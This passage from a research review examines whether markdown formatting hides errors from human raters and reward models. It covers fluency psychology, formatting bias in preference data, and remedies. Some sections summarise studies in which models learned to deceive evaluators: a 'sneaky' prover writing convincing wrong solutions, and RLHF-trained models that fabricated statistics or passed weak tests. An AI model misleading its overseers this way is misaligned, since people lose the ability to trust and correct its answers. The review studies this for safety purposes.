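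Explanations didn't always make people rely more on wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none at all. Three is a small sample, and the contradictions occurred naturally instead of being assigned at random, so something else about those questions may have made people suspicious. Still, at least some participants seem to have read the explanations closely enough to notice the contradictions.

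Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, varied how conversational a chatbot was. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent one prompt from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people seeing a conversational chatbot as less machine-like.

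They also tested ways to prompt users to check the answer. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the information before they could go on, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no such option. The warning alone did not reduce trust, but clicking the button did. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the group that had to click gives a fairer test of whether checking helps.

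Because every answer in this experiment was false, Liao and Sundar's results cannot separate leniency from lost sensitivity.

### How much of this carries over to markdown?

No experiment here combined fixed wording with known errors. The designs were:

| What the researchers changed | Same words in each version? | Right or wrong answers? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | No | Both | Marked errors |
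| Length, spelling and grammar | No | Both | Chose the better answer |
| Interface | Yes | Right only | Rated credibility |
| Explanations and sources | No | Both | Answered questions with a chatbot's help |
| Conversational tone | No | Wrong only | Rated credibility |

The findings on length probably apply best to real chatbot answers. When GPT-4o removed markdown from its answers for RM-Bench, the answers also became shorter, so people who compare typical formatted and plain answers are often comparing long and short ones too. If they rate longer answers as more accurate, a wrong formatted answer will benefit from its length, but this benefit would disappear if both versions contained the same words.

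Human raters may overlook errors in formatted answers if formatting makes the answers seem more assertive, since crowdworkers reported too few errors in answers that sounded assertive. A bold heading or a list of steps may seem more assertive than a paragraph with the same words, but this is a guess. Hosking and colleagues had a third group of crowdworkers rate how assertive each answer seemed, and could have tested the guess by showing them the same words in two layouts.

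Kim and colleagues' result on explanations is less relevant because explanations give the reader new information and reformatting doesn't. Their finding about the effect of contradictions may still apply to formatting, because noticing a contradiction requires connecting two statements, as finding a reasoning error does.

In the work on conversational tone, people trusted false health advice more when the chatbot seemed less like a machine. Headings and bullet points are less conversational than a few friendly paragraphs, so by Liao and Sundar's account they could make people more wary. The experiments on tone don't show whether markdown would raise or lower people's trust, let alone how it would affect their ability to find errors.

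Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that researchers could adapt to test the effect of markdown directly. They showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major false statements, each with or without a warning that the information might be inaccurate. Researchers could replace the warning with markdown, showing each kind of answer with or without formatting, but they would also need to ask participants to mark what they thought was false.

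### Should annotators, experts and ordinary users differ?

Paid annotators, experts and ordinary users probably differ a great deal in how many errors they catch in plain text. None of these experiments tested whether formatting affects these groups differently.

Annotators work quickly. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for checking a pair of answers against a list of error types. The median pay was over £13 an hour, so the median annotator spent less than three minutes on each pair, including reading both answers and looking up doubtful claims on Google or Wikipedia as instructed. Wu and Aji made their crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, while their experts took about two minutes over each one. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from time and care rather than knowledge.

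Raters' instructions also matter. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from people who had just looked for errors and from people who had not, and the first group's scores followed the errors more closely. An annotator asked to find mistakes and a user who wants a quick recipe may therefore react differently to the same formatted answer, even if they are equally able to spot its mistakes.

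Using more annotators does not solve the problem if researchers take a majority vote. Suppose three annotators each find 30% of errors independently. A majority vote would catch only 22% of errors, fewer than one annotator would find alone. Treating an answer as wrong whenever any annotator objects would catch 66%, but would also raise more false alarms. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and motivated annotators, or several annotators with a careful method of combining their judgements.

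Ordinary users are another case, because nobody has asked them to look for errors. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that studies of users often treat as one: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it against another source, and using it to make a decision. Formatting could affect any of these. A user might suspect a tidy list as readily as a paragraph but feel less need to check it, or might check neither but find the list easier to act on. The participants in Kim and colleagues' and Liao and Sundar's experiments acted as users, but they were answering a researcher's questions and had little to lose from a wrong answer. Someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine may check much more carefully.

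Formatting can't make people much worse at finding errors if they already miss most of them in plain text, and the same is true of the weaker reward models. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers gave a correct long answer an expected score of 59% against one with major errors. If both answers were in markdown and the crowdworkers could no longer tell them apart, the score would fall by only nine points, to 50%. The experts' score started at 83% and could fall by 33 points. Formatting might still sway crowdworkers more than experts when only one answer is in markdown, as in the simple model of a judge that misses many errors. But if markdown hides errors, the effect should be easier to see in people who normally find them.

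Suppose the missing experiment were run and markdown removed a quarter of each group's advantage over chance. The experts' share of correct choices would fall from about 83% to 74%, and the researchers would need roughly 400 judgements in each layout to detect the fall with the usual 80% power. The crowdworkers' share would fall from 59% to 57%, and detecting that would take about 6,900 judgements in each layout. A study with several hundred crowdworkers could easily miss an effect that matters for more careful readers.

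## Why might layout conceal a mistake, and why might it expose one?

Layout could make people trust an answer too readily or read only parts of it. It could also separate the steps so clearly that a wrong one stands out. Psychologists have studied these possibilities with colours, fonts and trick questions, and their results suggest that making text easier to read makes it seem at most slightly truer. It probably matters more whether a layout keeps the information a reader needs to check each step. If so, the same list could expose one kind of error and conceal another.

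### Do people believe text that is easy to read?

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily people take in information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that stood out clearly and others in colours that were harder to read. People judged the harder statements true at the rate expected by chance, and the clear ones true more often.

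Reber and Schwarz tested 229 students on 32 statements and found a small effect of about 0.13 standard deviations. If markdown lowered suspicion of every answer by that much, a rater who flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in plain text would be slightly more lenient in markdown, flagging about 65% and 17%.

Even this small effect may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect of colour contrast on judged truth in two online experiments, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. After combining their results with published ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

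Contrast has a much larger effect on how attractive a statement looks. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, had people rate trivia statements from 1 to 6, either from "definitely false" to "definitely true" or from "ugly" to "pretty". Some statements also repeated, in different words, something that the participants had read earlier. The average increases in the ratings were:

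| What changed | Rating | First experiment (264 people) | Second experiment (102 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High contrast instead of low | Truth | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| High contrast instead of low | Prettiness | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Familiar content instead of new | Truth | 0.43 | 0.82 |

A rater could therefore find a neat answer much more pleasant than a plain one but believe it only a little more, or no more. The rater would then prefer formatted answers, but the formatting would hide few errors. Half of the trivia statements were false, but Vogel and colleagues averaged the ratings of true and false statements together, so the small rise in truth ratings could reflect leniency toward all statements or a change in how well raters told true from false.

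Bullet points may not affect readers the way colour contrast does. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists contrast, readable handwriting and print fonts among the things that make text easier to process. A bulleted list changes none of these. It makes individual points easier to find, which may or may not make the text feel easier to read.

Readers might also take a tidy layout as a sign that the writer was careful. None of the studies reviewed here tested this, but people can learn such associations. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) argues that people trust fluent statements, meaning those that are easy to process, because fluency and truth usually go together in their experience. When he made fluent statements more likely to be false during a learning phase, people began to judge them as less true. If readers have learned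 to trust headings and lists because careful human writers use them, they may also trust a chatbot's lists, although a chatbot can produce them with almost no effort. This would make readers more lenient towards both right and wrong answers, and the effect should fade in people who have seen many tidy answers turn out to be wrong.

### Does harder reading make people more careful?

Most people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed this question in either a clear black font or a grey, script-like one. They warned participants that some questions might be faulty and told them to answer those with "can't say". Participants also answered a sound question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and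 pocket knives.

A second experiment replaced Moses with Joshua, whom the question described as swallowed by something (in the Bible it was Jonah). Kwon (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, later repeated the Moses experiment online as a student project. The results were:

| Experiment | Missed the error, easy font | Missed the error, hard font | Answered the sound question correctly, easy font | Answered the sound question correctly, hard font |
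|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, 32 students | 88% | 53% | 88% | 53% |
| Joshua, 60 students | 47% | 23% | 63% | 50% |
| Moses, 52 people online | 92% | 69% | 50% | 58% |

In all three experiments, people missed the error more often in the easy font. But in both of Song and Schwarz's experiments, fewer people correctly answered "Switzerland" to the question without an error when it was in the hard font. They conclude that a hard font makes people doubt the first answer that comes to mind, whether it is right or wrong. Kwon did not find this drop in correct answers, though a difference of two people in 26 would hardly show one.

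The drop in missed errors in Song and Schwarz's study may reflect greater suspicion of every question rather than greater sensitivity to errors. No participant wrongly called the sound question faulty in either font, but a single, obviously sound question is a poor test of false alarms. If it arouses almost no suspicion, a rater can become much more suspicious of everything and still not flag it.

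The broader claim that hard-to-read text makes people reason better has not held up. In its best-known test, people solved more counterintuitive maths problems in a hard-to-read font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. The more than 7,000 participants averaged 1.43 correct answers out of three with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one. Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little evidence that the fonts made them think more analytically.

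*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (2014) describes a familiar limitation of two experiments on logic problems. The first found a benefit and the second failed to replicate it, but both measured only the share of correct answers, so neither could separate sensitivity from leniency.

Removing markdown from an answer is therefore unlikely to make raters more careful just because the plain version is harder to read. If plain text helps them find errors, it more likely does so by changing what they read and in what order.

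### Where the reader looks

Readers short of time may look at the headings and bold words and skip much of the rest. They would then miss errors in the text they skipped, but might notice errors in bold more easily. None of the studies reviewed here tracked readers' eyes over formatted answers, so it is unclear how much readers skip.

An older version of the Moses experiment suggests that prominence matters. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020) recounts that Erickson and Mattson first asked people four faulty questions of this kind, and people missed 52.3% of the errors. When they turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong word, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", people missed only 26.5%. Part of the improvement may have come from asking for a true-or-false judgement, since that directs people to the truth of the statement. But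 a layout that puts the wrong word in bold or at the start of a bullet point could expose it in a similar way.

### One wrong step in three layouts

Suppose that a jacket costs £80. A shop takes 25% off, then takes a further 10% off the reduced price. The jacket should cost £54, but a chatbot makes a mistake in the third of its four steps. In prose, it writes:

> The first discount is 25% of £80, which is £20. That brings the price down to £60. The second discount is 10% of the reduced price, which is £8. The jacket therefore costs £60 minus £8, or £52.

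The same words as numbered steps are:

> 1. The first discount is 25% of £80, which is £20.
> 2. That brings the price down to £60.
> 3. The second discount is 10% of the reduced price, which is £8.
> 4. The jacket therefore costs £60 minus £8, or £52.

Chatbots and people often shorten lists, however, and drop the words that link one step to the next:

> - First discount: £20
> - Reduced price: £60
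> - Second discount: £8
> - Final price: £52

The mistake is probably easiest to find in the numbered steps. The third step describes its calculation, and the £60 it needs is on the line above. The reader can check the lines one at a time and tell someone else that step 3 is wrong. The prose contains the same information, but the reader has to divide it into steps.

In the shortened list, the third step gives only a result. To check it, the reader has to find the 10% in the question, see that it applies to the reduced price, bring down the £60 and multiply. That is four operations instead of two. If a hurried reader completes each one 90% of the time, the chance of finding the mistake falls from 81% (0.9²) to 66% (0.9⁴). False alarms need not fall as well, so this would be a loss of sensitivity.

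Bold text could make a mistake even harder to notice. If only the results are in bold, a skimming reader sees £20, £60, £8 and £52. Nothing looks wrong because the subtractions are correct (£80 − £20 = £60 and £60 − £8 = £52).

A table could do the opposite, provided that it includes the inputs:

| Discount | Taken off | Amount | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £80 | £20 | £60 |
| 10% | £60 | £8 | £52 |

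The second row now puts 10%, £60 and £8 side by side. If the chatbot had worked out the discount from the original price, a table that accurately showed its calculation would have £80 in the second row, where the reader expects the £60 from the end of the first. If the chatbot left out the starting price, its cell would be empty. A table without the "Taken off" column would lose most of these advantages.

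The kind of mistake matters as well. Suppose that the third step read "10% of £60, which is £8". A reader could see that this is wrong without looking at any other line. In the shortened list, though, it would again become "Second discount: £8", and the two mistakes would look identical. A wrong date loses nothing when a list becomes terse, because "Launched: 1992" can be looked up as easily as a full sentence. With the same 90% chance for each operation, the detection rates would be:

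| Mistake | Prose or numbered steps | Shortened list |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong date that the reader looks up | 90% | 90% |
| A wrong calculation within one step | 90% | 66% |
| A wrong calculation that depends on an earlier step | 81% | 66% |

These numbers are invented and leave out any benefit of numbering, but they lead to a testable prediction. Breaking an answer into items should do little harm, and may help, as long as each item keeps its reasons and inputs. Dropping the reasons and inputs should make reasoning errors harder to find, while simple factual errors should stay about as easy to find as before. An experiment that pools all errors could miss both effects. If numbered steps raised detection by ten points for half the errors, and shortened lists lowered it by ten points for the other half, the average change would be zero.

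The prediction also complicates the advice to keep the words fixed. A study that kept them fixed would compare the prose with the numbered steps and might find layout harmless. But in everyday use, the harm may come from the shortened list, where the format encouraged the writer to leave words out.

### Training answers to be easier to check

The best evidence that an answer's form affects how well people check it comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a language model, the prover, to solve school maths problems. When they rewarded it only for correct final answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, repeated the work in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

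The researchers then added a second, much smaller model, the verifier, and trained it to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In its helpful role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did so. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, including errors it had missed.

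To test whether this also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so accepting every solution would have scored 50%. People became slower and less accurate with the prover that had learned only from final answers. With the helpful solutions from the verifier game, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds. They ended up about as accurate as with the original model, although the new model solved many more problems.

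Kirchner and colleagues found that the same people can be better or worse at judging similar maths depending on how a model writes it out. But they did not vary layout or require any particular structure, and the wording of the solutions changed throughout training, so their results don't show that numbered steps help.

The incorrect solutions offer some support for checking one part at a time. GPT-4 scored small portions of each solution for validity. Over the rounds, the average score of the sneaky solutions rose, but the score of the weakest portion stayed very low. A rater who relied on an overall impression would have judged these solutions more and more favourably, while one who examined each part could still have found the flaw. In a small pilot, people also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have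 affected the result.

None of the studies reviewed here directly compared checking item by item with judging a whole answer. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had people and models mark the exact words that contained an error, but did not ask other raters for overall scores. When they asked Llama 3.3 to reason before marking, it marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4 and agreed less with the researchers' own marks, because it dismissed some errors while reasoning.

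Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it solve fewer problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that in Kirchner and colleagues' work, the model that trained with the verifier solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one that trained only for correctness. The paper proposes having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. The translator has to be faithful to the original solution, because if it corrected the £8 to £6, the reader would approve a solution that the first model never produced.

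### A simpler explanation for model raters

Model raters don't see colours or fonts, and they process every word of an answer. A simpler explanation for their preference for markdown is that formatted answers won more often in their training data. The models would then learn that markdown predicts a win, just as they learn that correctness does.

For a reward model, the simplest version of this is a score of

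r = aC + bF,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and F is 1 for markdown and 0 for plain text. Suppose that, among equally correct answers in the training data, the formatted one won 70% of the time. (This figure is invented, and none of the studies reviewed here measured the real one.) The Bradley–Terry model then gives b = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. If a is 1.6, the reward model's predictions are:

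| Comparison | Right answer's lead | Chance of preferring the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 1.6 | 83% |
| Both markdown | 1.6 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 1.6 | 83% |
| Right plain, wrong markdown | 1.6 − 0.85 = 0.75 | 68% |

The reward model is therefore as sensitive to errors in markdown answers as to errors in plain text. It would be less sensitive only if it had a further term, such as −kCF, that made correctness count for less in formatted answers. It would not learn such a term just because formatted answers win more often.

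The same reasoning applies to a language model judge that flags errors. A bonus for layout lowers the error scores it gives to right and wrong answers equally, so it flags fewer answers but distinguishes right answers from wrong ones just as well.

A shortcut of this kind can still make a reward model worse at finding errors, but the harm applies to every layout. Training changes a reward model less when it already predicts the label confidently. In the example, the model gives a right answer with markdown a 92% chance of beating a wrong one in plain text, so it learns less from that pair than from one with matching layouts.

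Kirchner and colleagues describe a similar danger for their verifier, which can learn to recognise formats instead of errors if the helpful and sneaky solutions are formatted differently. By the end of the first training round, a very small model could tell the two kinds of solution apart almost perfectly, while in the last round it did little better than chance. They suspect that easily separated solutions do not help a verifier become more robust. A verifier trained on such solutions would also be poor at finding errors in plain text, so a low score on formatted answers alone would not show that markdown caused it.

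The simple explanation fails if the effect of an error on the training labels already depends on layout. Suppose human annotators miss more errors in shortened lists than in prose. Right answers would then beat wrong ones by a smaller margin when both are shortened lists. A reward model that fits those labels accurately would learn to penalize errors less in such lists, even if it had no difficulty reading lists itself.

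## What follows for training on preferences?

A reward model that fits its labels reproduces the raters' tastes and oversights. Training then favors answers that score well, so a small bias in the labels can greatly change how a chatbot writes. There is good evidence that training increases the use of lists and bold text in this way. Whether accuracy also suffers depends largely on how well raters find errors when both answers have markdown, which none of the studies reviewed here measured.

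### How a mild preference grows

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 preference pairs from Skywork's training data. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, that answer won 65.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite win rates of 56% to 63% for the longer answer in open preference datasets. The answers also differed in content, so we can't conclude from these figures that raters liked the lists or the length for their own sake.

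If a reward model attributes the whole 65.5% to formatting, the Bradley–Terry formula gives formatted answers a bonus of ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 points. The model then correctly predicts that a formatted answer beats an equally good plain one about two times in three. But because the formatted answer always scores higher in such a pair, a method that picks the higher score will choose it every time.

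Bharadwaj and colleagues then isolated structure by using GPT-4o to rewrite each answer twice, as Reber and colleagues recommend. On these pairs, reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, up from 65.5%. People who judged 100 of the pairs preferred structure about as often, so the rise may not be a distortion that the models introduced. However, three people judged each pair and the majority decided, which exaggerates a mild preference. If each person independently chose structure 75% of the time, the majority would choose it 84% of the time. The instructions also asked participants to pay close attention to formatting, so they may have cared about it more than usual.

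A reward model can acquire a strong preference from very few examples. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with preference pairs from a public collection called UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained the format they were studying. They then added pairs with identical content in which the formatted answer always won. After training on each mixture, the reward model chose the formatted version of 200 otherwise identical pairs this often:

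| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold | Chose list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The data contained at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. This small number can matter because a formatting bonus cancels out when both answers have the same layout. The reward model therefore learns the size of the bonus only from mixed pairs, where the layouts differ, and here the formatted answer was preferred in all of them. Ordinary data contains thousands of mixed pairs with conflicting labels, so adding a few hundred more would have much less influence.

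In the last step, developers usually train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty, weighted by η, for moving too far from its starting point. In theory, the best compromise multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/η), where r is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A score bonus of b for formatting therefore multiplies the odds of a formatted answer over an equally good unformatted one by e^(b/η). With b = 0.64 and η = 0.1, that factor is about 600, so a chatbot that used lists in 27% of its answers would end up using them in more than 99%.

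Real training stops well short of this, but it moves in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 8B that had not yet had preference training and trained it with a reward model that had learned from both kinds of added pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs of its own answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts it as it writes and receives scores. The results, in percent, were:

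| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.4 | 27.0 | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2 | 44.8 | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

Three rounds of DPO produced more formatting than one round with the same number of prompts. In each round after the first, the reward model scores new answers from a chatbot that already uses more lists, so its preference for lists can increase their use further. Even without retraining, picking the highest-scoring answer from more attempts raised the share of answers with lists from 57.1% to 64.4% in another version of Llama 3.

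Zhang and colleagues also report on two chatbots that other developers trained from the same starting point with their own reward models, without the added pairs. These chatbots used lists in 49% and 57% of their answers. Ordinary preference data can evidently have a similar effect, although some of the lists may have come with better answers.

Accuracy had little relation to formatting. School maths scores rose with DPO and fell by 3.3 points with PPO, but the score of one of the other developers' chatbots, also trained with PPO, fell by 2.8 points. PPO may therefore explain the fall better than the added pairs do. These tests check final answers and whether programs work, so they would not detect an increase in false statements in, for example, a list of historical events.

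### When every answer has bullet points

If right and wrong answers use markdown equally often, a preference for markdown favors the right answer as often as the wrong one in pairs where only one answer has it. Once nearly every answer has markdown, few such pairs remain, so the preference affects few labels. The accuracy of the labels then depends on how well raters detect errors in formatted answers.

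Hidden errors affect labels differently from a preference for formatting, because raters who miss an error have to guess. In the simple model used earlier for language model judges, a rater finds the error with probability d and otherwise guesses, so the label is right with probability (1 + d) / 2. With a detection rate of 70%, 85% of the labels are right. If markdown lowers the detection rate to 55%, 77.5% of the labels are right.

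Now compare two raters. One finds 70% of errors in either layout but, after missing an error in a mixed pair, chooses the markdown answer 70% of the time. The other has no preference but finds only 55% of errors in markdown. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to have markdown, the share of correct labels is:

| Answers with markdown | Rater who prefers markdown | Rater who misses errors in markdown |
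|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| 27% | 85% | 83.0% |
| 56% | 85% | 80.8% |
| 95% | 85% | 77.9% |
| All | 85% | 77.5% |

The first rater's preference for markdown does not lower average accuracy. In mixed pairs, this rater chooses correctly 91% of the time when the right answer has the markdown and 79% when the wrong one does, which averages to 85%. The second rater is bad at checking formatted answers, so preference training would make missed errors steadily more common by producing more of those answers.

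Zhang and colleagues give an example of a harmless preference for formatting. GPT-4 compared two solutions to a problem about the shadow of a 60-metre building, and it reversed its ranking when the researchers added bold text to the lower-ranked one. Both solutions gave the correct length, about 148.5 metres, so GPT-4 rewarded formatting but not a mistake.

The argument fails if wrong answers have markdown more often than the right answers they compete with. If the wrong answer has it in three quarters of mixed pairs, the first rater's accuracy on those pairs falls from 85% to 82%. The harm is greater with a weaker rater. In the simple model, a judge that finds 40% of errors and strongly prefers markdown picks a formatted wrong answer over a plain right one slightly more than half the time. A reward model that learned from many such pairs would score formatted wrong answers higher, and training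 would make the chatbot produce more of them.

Such an imbalance is most likely when the two answers come from different chatbots, because a weak chatbot with a polished style may be compared with a stronger but plainer one. One public collection that Zhang and colleagues describe contains votes on answers from more than 70 models. When both answers come from the same chatbot, an imbalance arises only if its formatted answers to a question are wrong more often than its plain answers to the same question. None of the studies reviewed here measured whether this happens.

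Formatting may also never become uniform enough for the preference to cancel out. An answer can always have more headings, more bold words or another table. It can also keep getting longer, at least until readers lose patience. A reward model that rewards these features will still favour the more elaborate of two answers, even when both use bullet points.

### How much harm do missed errors do?

If the share of correct labels falls from 85% to 77.5%, right answers still win most comparisons, so the fall alone does not train a reward model to score errors higher. In Bradley–Terry terms, right answers' average lead shrinks from ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73 points to ln(0.775 / 0.225) = 1.24, a loss of more than a quarter. Developers could partly compensate by collecting more labels. They would need about 2.2 times as many to establish with equal confidence that right answers win more often than chance.

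More labels would not help with errors that raters never see. Suppose that markdown leaves the detection rate at 70% for most errors but lowers it to zero for one kind, such as a missing step in a shortened list, which makes up 21% of all errors. The average detection rate would be about 55%, but on the undetected kind raters would split their votes evenly between right and wrong answers, however many votes were collected. The reward model would therefore not learn to penalise these errors. If training removed the visible errors, the undetected ones would make up a larger share of those that remained.

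The smaller lead for right answers also makes a formatting bonus more likely to change which answer wins. A bonus of 1.5 points would not outweigh a lead of 1.73, but it would outweigh one of 1.24, so a formatted wrong answer would score higher than a plain right one. In mixed pairs, hidden errors and a preference for lists can therefore do more harm together than either would alone.

### Do reward models that resist style train better chatbots?

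Liu and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RM-Bench predicts how well a chatbot trained with it performs. They used four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different collection, and the four chatbots trained with them. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced chatbots that lost less of their score when an evaluation controlled for length and markdown. This suggests that training with a reward model that is less swayed by style makes a chatbot's score depend less on style.

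The link to accuracy is weaker. Across tests of maths, code and safety, the correlation between the reward models' scores and the chatbots' performance was r = 0.55, which accounts for 30% of the variation. If there were no true correlation, a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Even that probably overstates the evidence. The p-value is consistent with twelve data points, presumably one for each of four reward models in three domains. The points are not independent, because each reward model supplies three of them. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85. With only four independent points, the same correlation would have a p-value of 0.45.

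Liu and colleagues also used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, because chatbots usually write code answers in similar markdown. This follows the argument above that a preference for style matters little when all the answers share one. But Normal accuracy also includes concise and plain answers, so the correlation is weak evidence about errors in markdown specifically. A third of the tests are also on safety, where the reward model does not have to find a factual or reasoning error.

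### Can training make errors harder for people to find?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that preference training can make people worse at judging a model's answers. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the sequence of labels, reward model and training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and computing and engineering students had ten minutes to test it.

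For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model specific to the task and another with a general one, which had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the few simple tests that people tend to write. The results were:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after | Change in answers accepted |
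|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Passage, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate. In programming, the detection rate fell from 70.4% to 52.1%, slightly more than the fall from 70% to 55% in the invented example.

The figures also allow a rough check on whether people merely became more lenient. Raters make mistakes by accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. If the models' accuracy stayed the same, accepting more wrong answers raises both mistakes and acceptances, while rejecting fewer right answers raises acceptances but lowers mistakes. In programming, mistakes rose by 14.4 points and acceptances by 14.3, so nearly all the change came from accepting more wrong programs, and raters rejected right programs about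 as often as before. In the passage tasks, rejections of right answers rose by about 4.8% of all answers with the specific reward model and fell by about 1% with the general one. Raters who had only become more lenient should have rejected clearly fewer right answers. These results fit better with raters becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the estimate is crude and the study used only 250 questions per task.

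Layout probably played little part. Wen and colleagues did not measure markdown, and the arguments they print are mostly ordinary prose. They attribute the effect to better fabricated evidence, more consistent arguments for the wrong answer and subtler fallacies. In one case, the evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because the trained model supported it with invented statistics. Some of the arguments put supposed quotations in tags, which may have made them look more authoritative, but the false content was the main reason they persuaded evaluators.

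In programming, the trained model's code had less visible structure, with fewer helper functions (small, named parts of a program that each do one job) and more tangled sequences of conditions. In one comparison, evaluators easily found the original model's error because it was in a separate function for checking values. The trained model's program had no such divisions, so evaluators relied on their own tests, all of which it passed. This is the opposite of hiding errors with more formatting, and it supports the idea that clear divisions can help people find a faulty step.

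Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, using the known answers or the full set of tests. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the original rewards. The misleading behaviour therefore came largely from the mismatch between the original rewards and correctness.

### Removing markdown or matching layouts

The most direct remedy is to remove the formatting before anyone rates the answers. Raters then cannot prefer an answer for its markdown, judge it more leniently because of it, or miss an error because of where the bold text falls. But this does not restore any reasoning that the chatbot left out when it wrote a list, and it can make a table harder to check. The labels also contain no information about which layouts readers find useful, so training on them does not teach the model to produce those layouts or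 avoid bad ones.

Developers can instead give both answers in each pair the same layout. As with model judges, this stops a preference for lists from determining the label, but it does not restore lost sensitivity to errors. It also changes little when most pairs already match.

The simplest way to match the layouts is to delete every pair in which either answer has bold text or lists. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and it removed 57% of their data. The resulting reward model chose formatted answers about half the time, as intended, but its accuracy on a general test fell from 98.3% to 92.2% in ordinary chat and from 85.1% to 81.4% in reasoning. Rewriting one answer to match the other would keep the data but might change its content.

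Their alternative reward model produces two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. Training penalises any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items, so that the preference for formatting affects only the formatting score. With their best settings, the preference almost disappeared, chat accuracy was 97.2% and reasoning accuracy rose to 89.7%. Like SteerRM and patterning, this method corrects a bonus for style but can't restore information about errors that the raters missed.

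### Style control in public voting

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, so a chatbot could climb the ranking by formatting its answers more heavily. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site at the time, added style to the Bradley–Terry regression that produces the scores. In simplified form, the log-odds that users prefer model A's answer to model B's are

(s_A − s_B) + g₁ × (difference in length) + g₂ × (difference in headings) + g₃ × (difference in bold text) + g₄ × (difference in lists).

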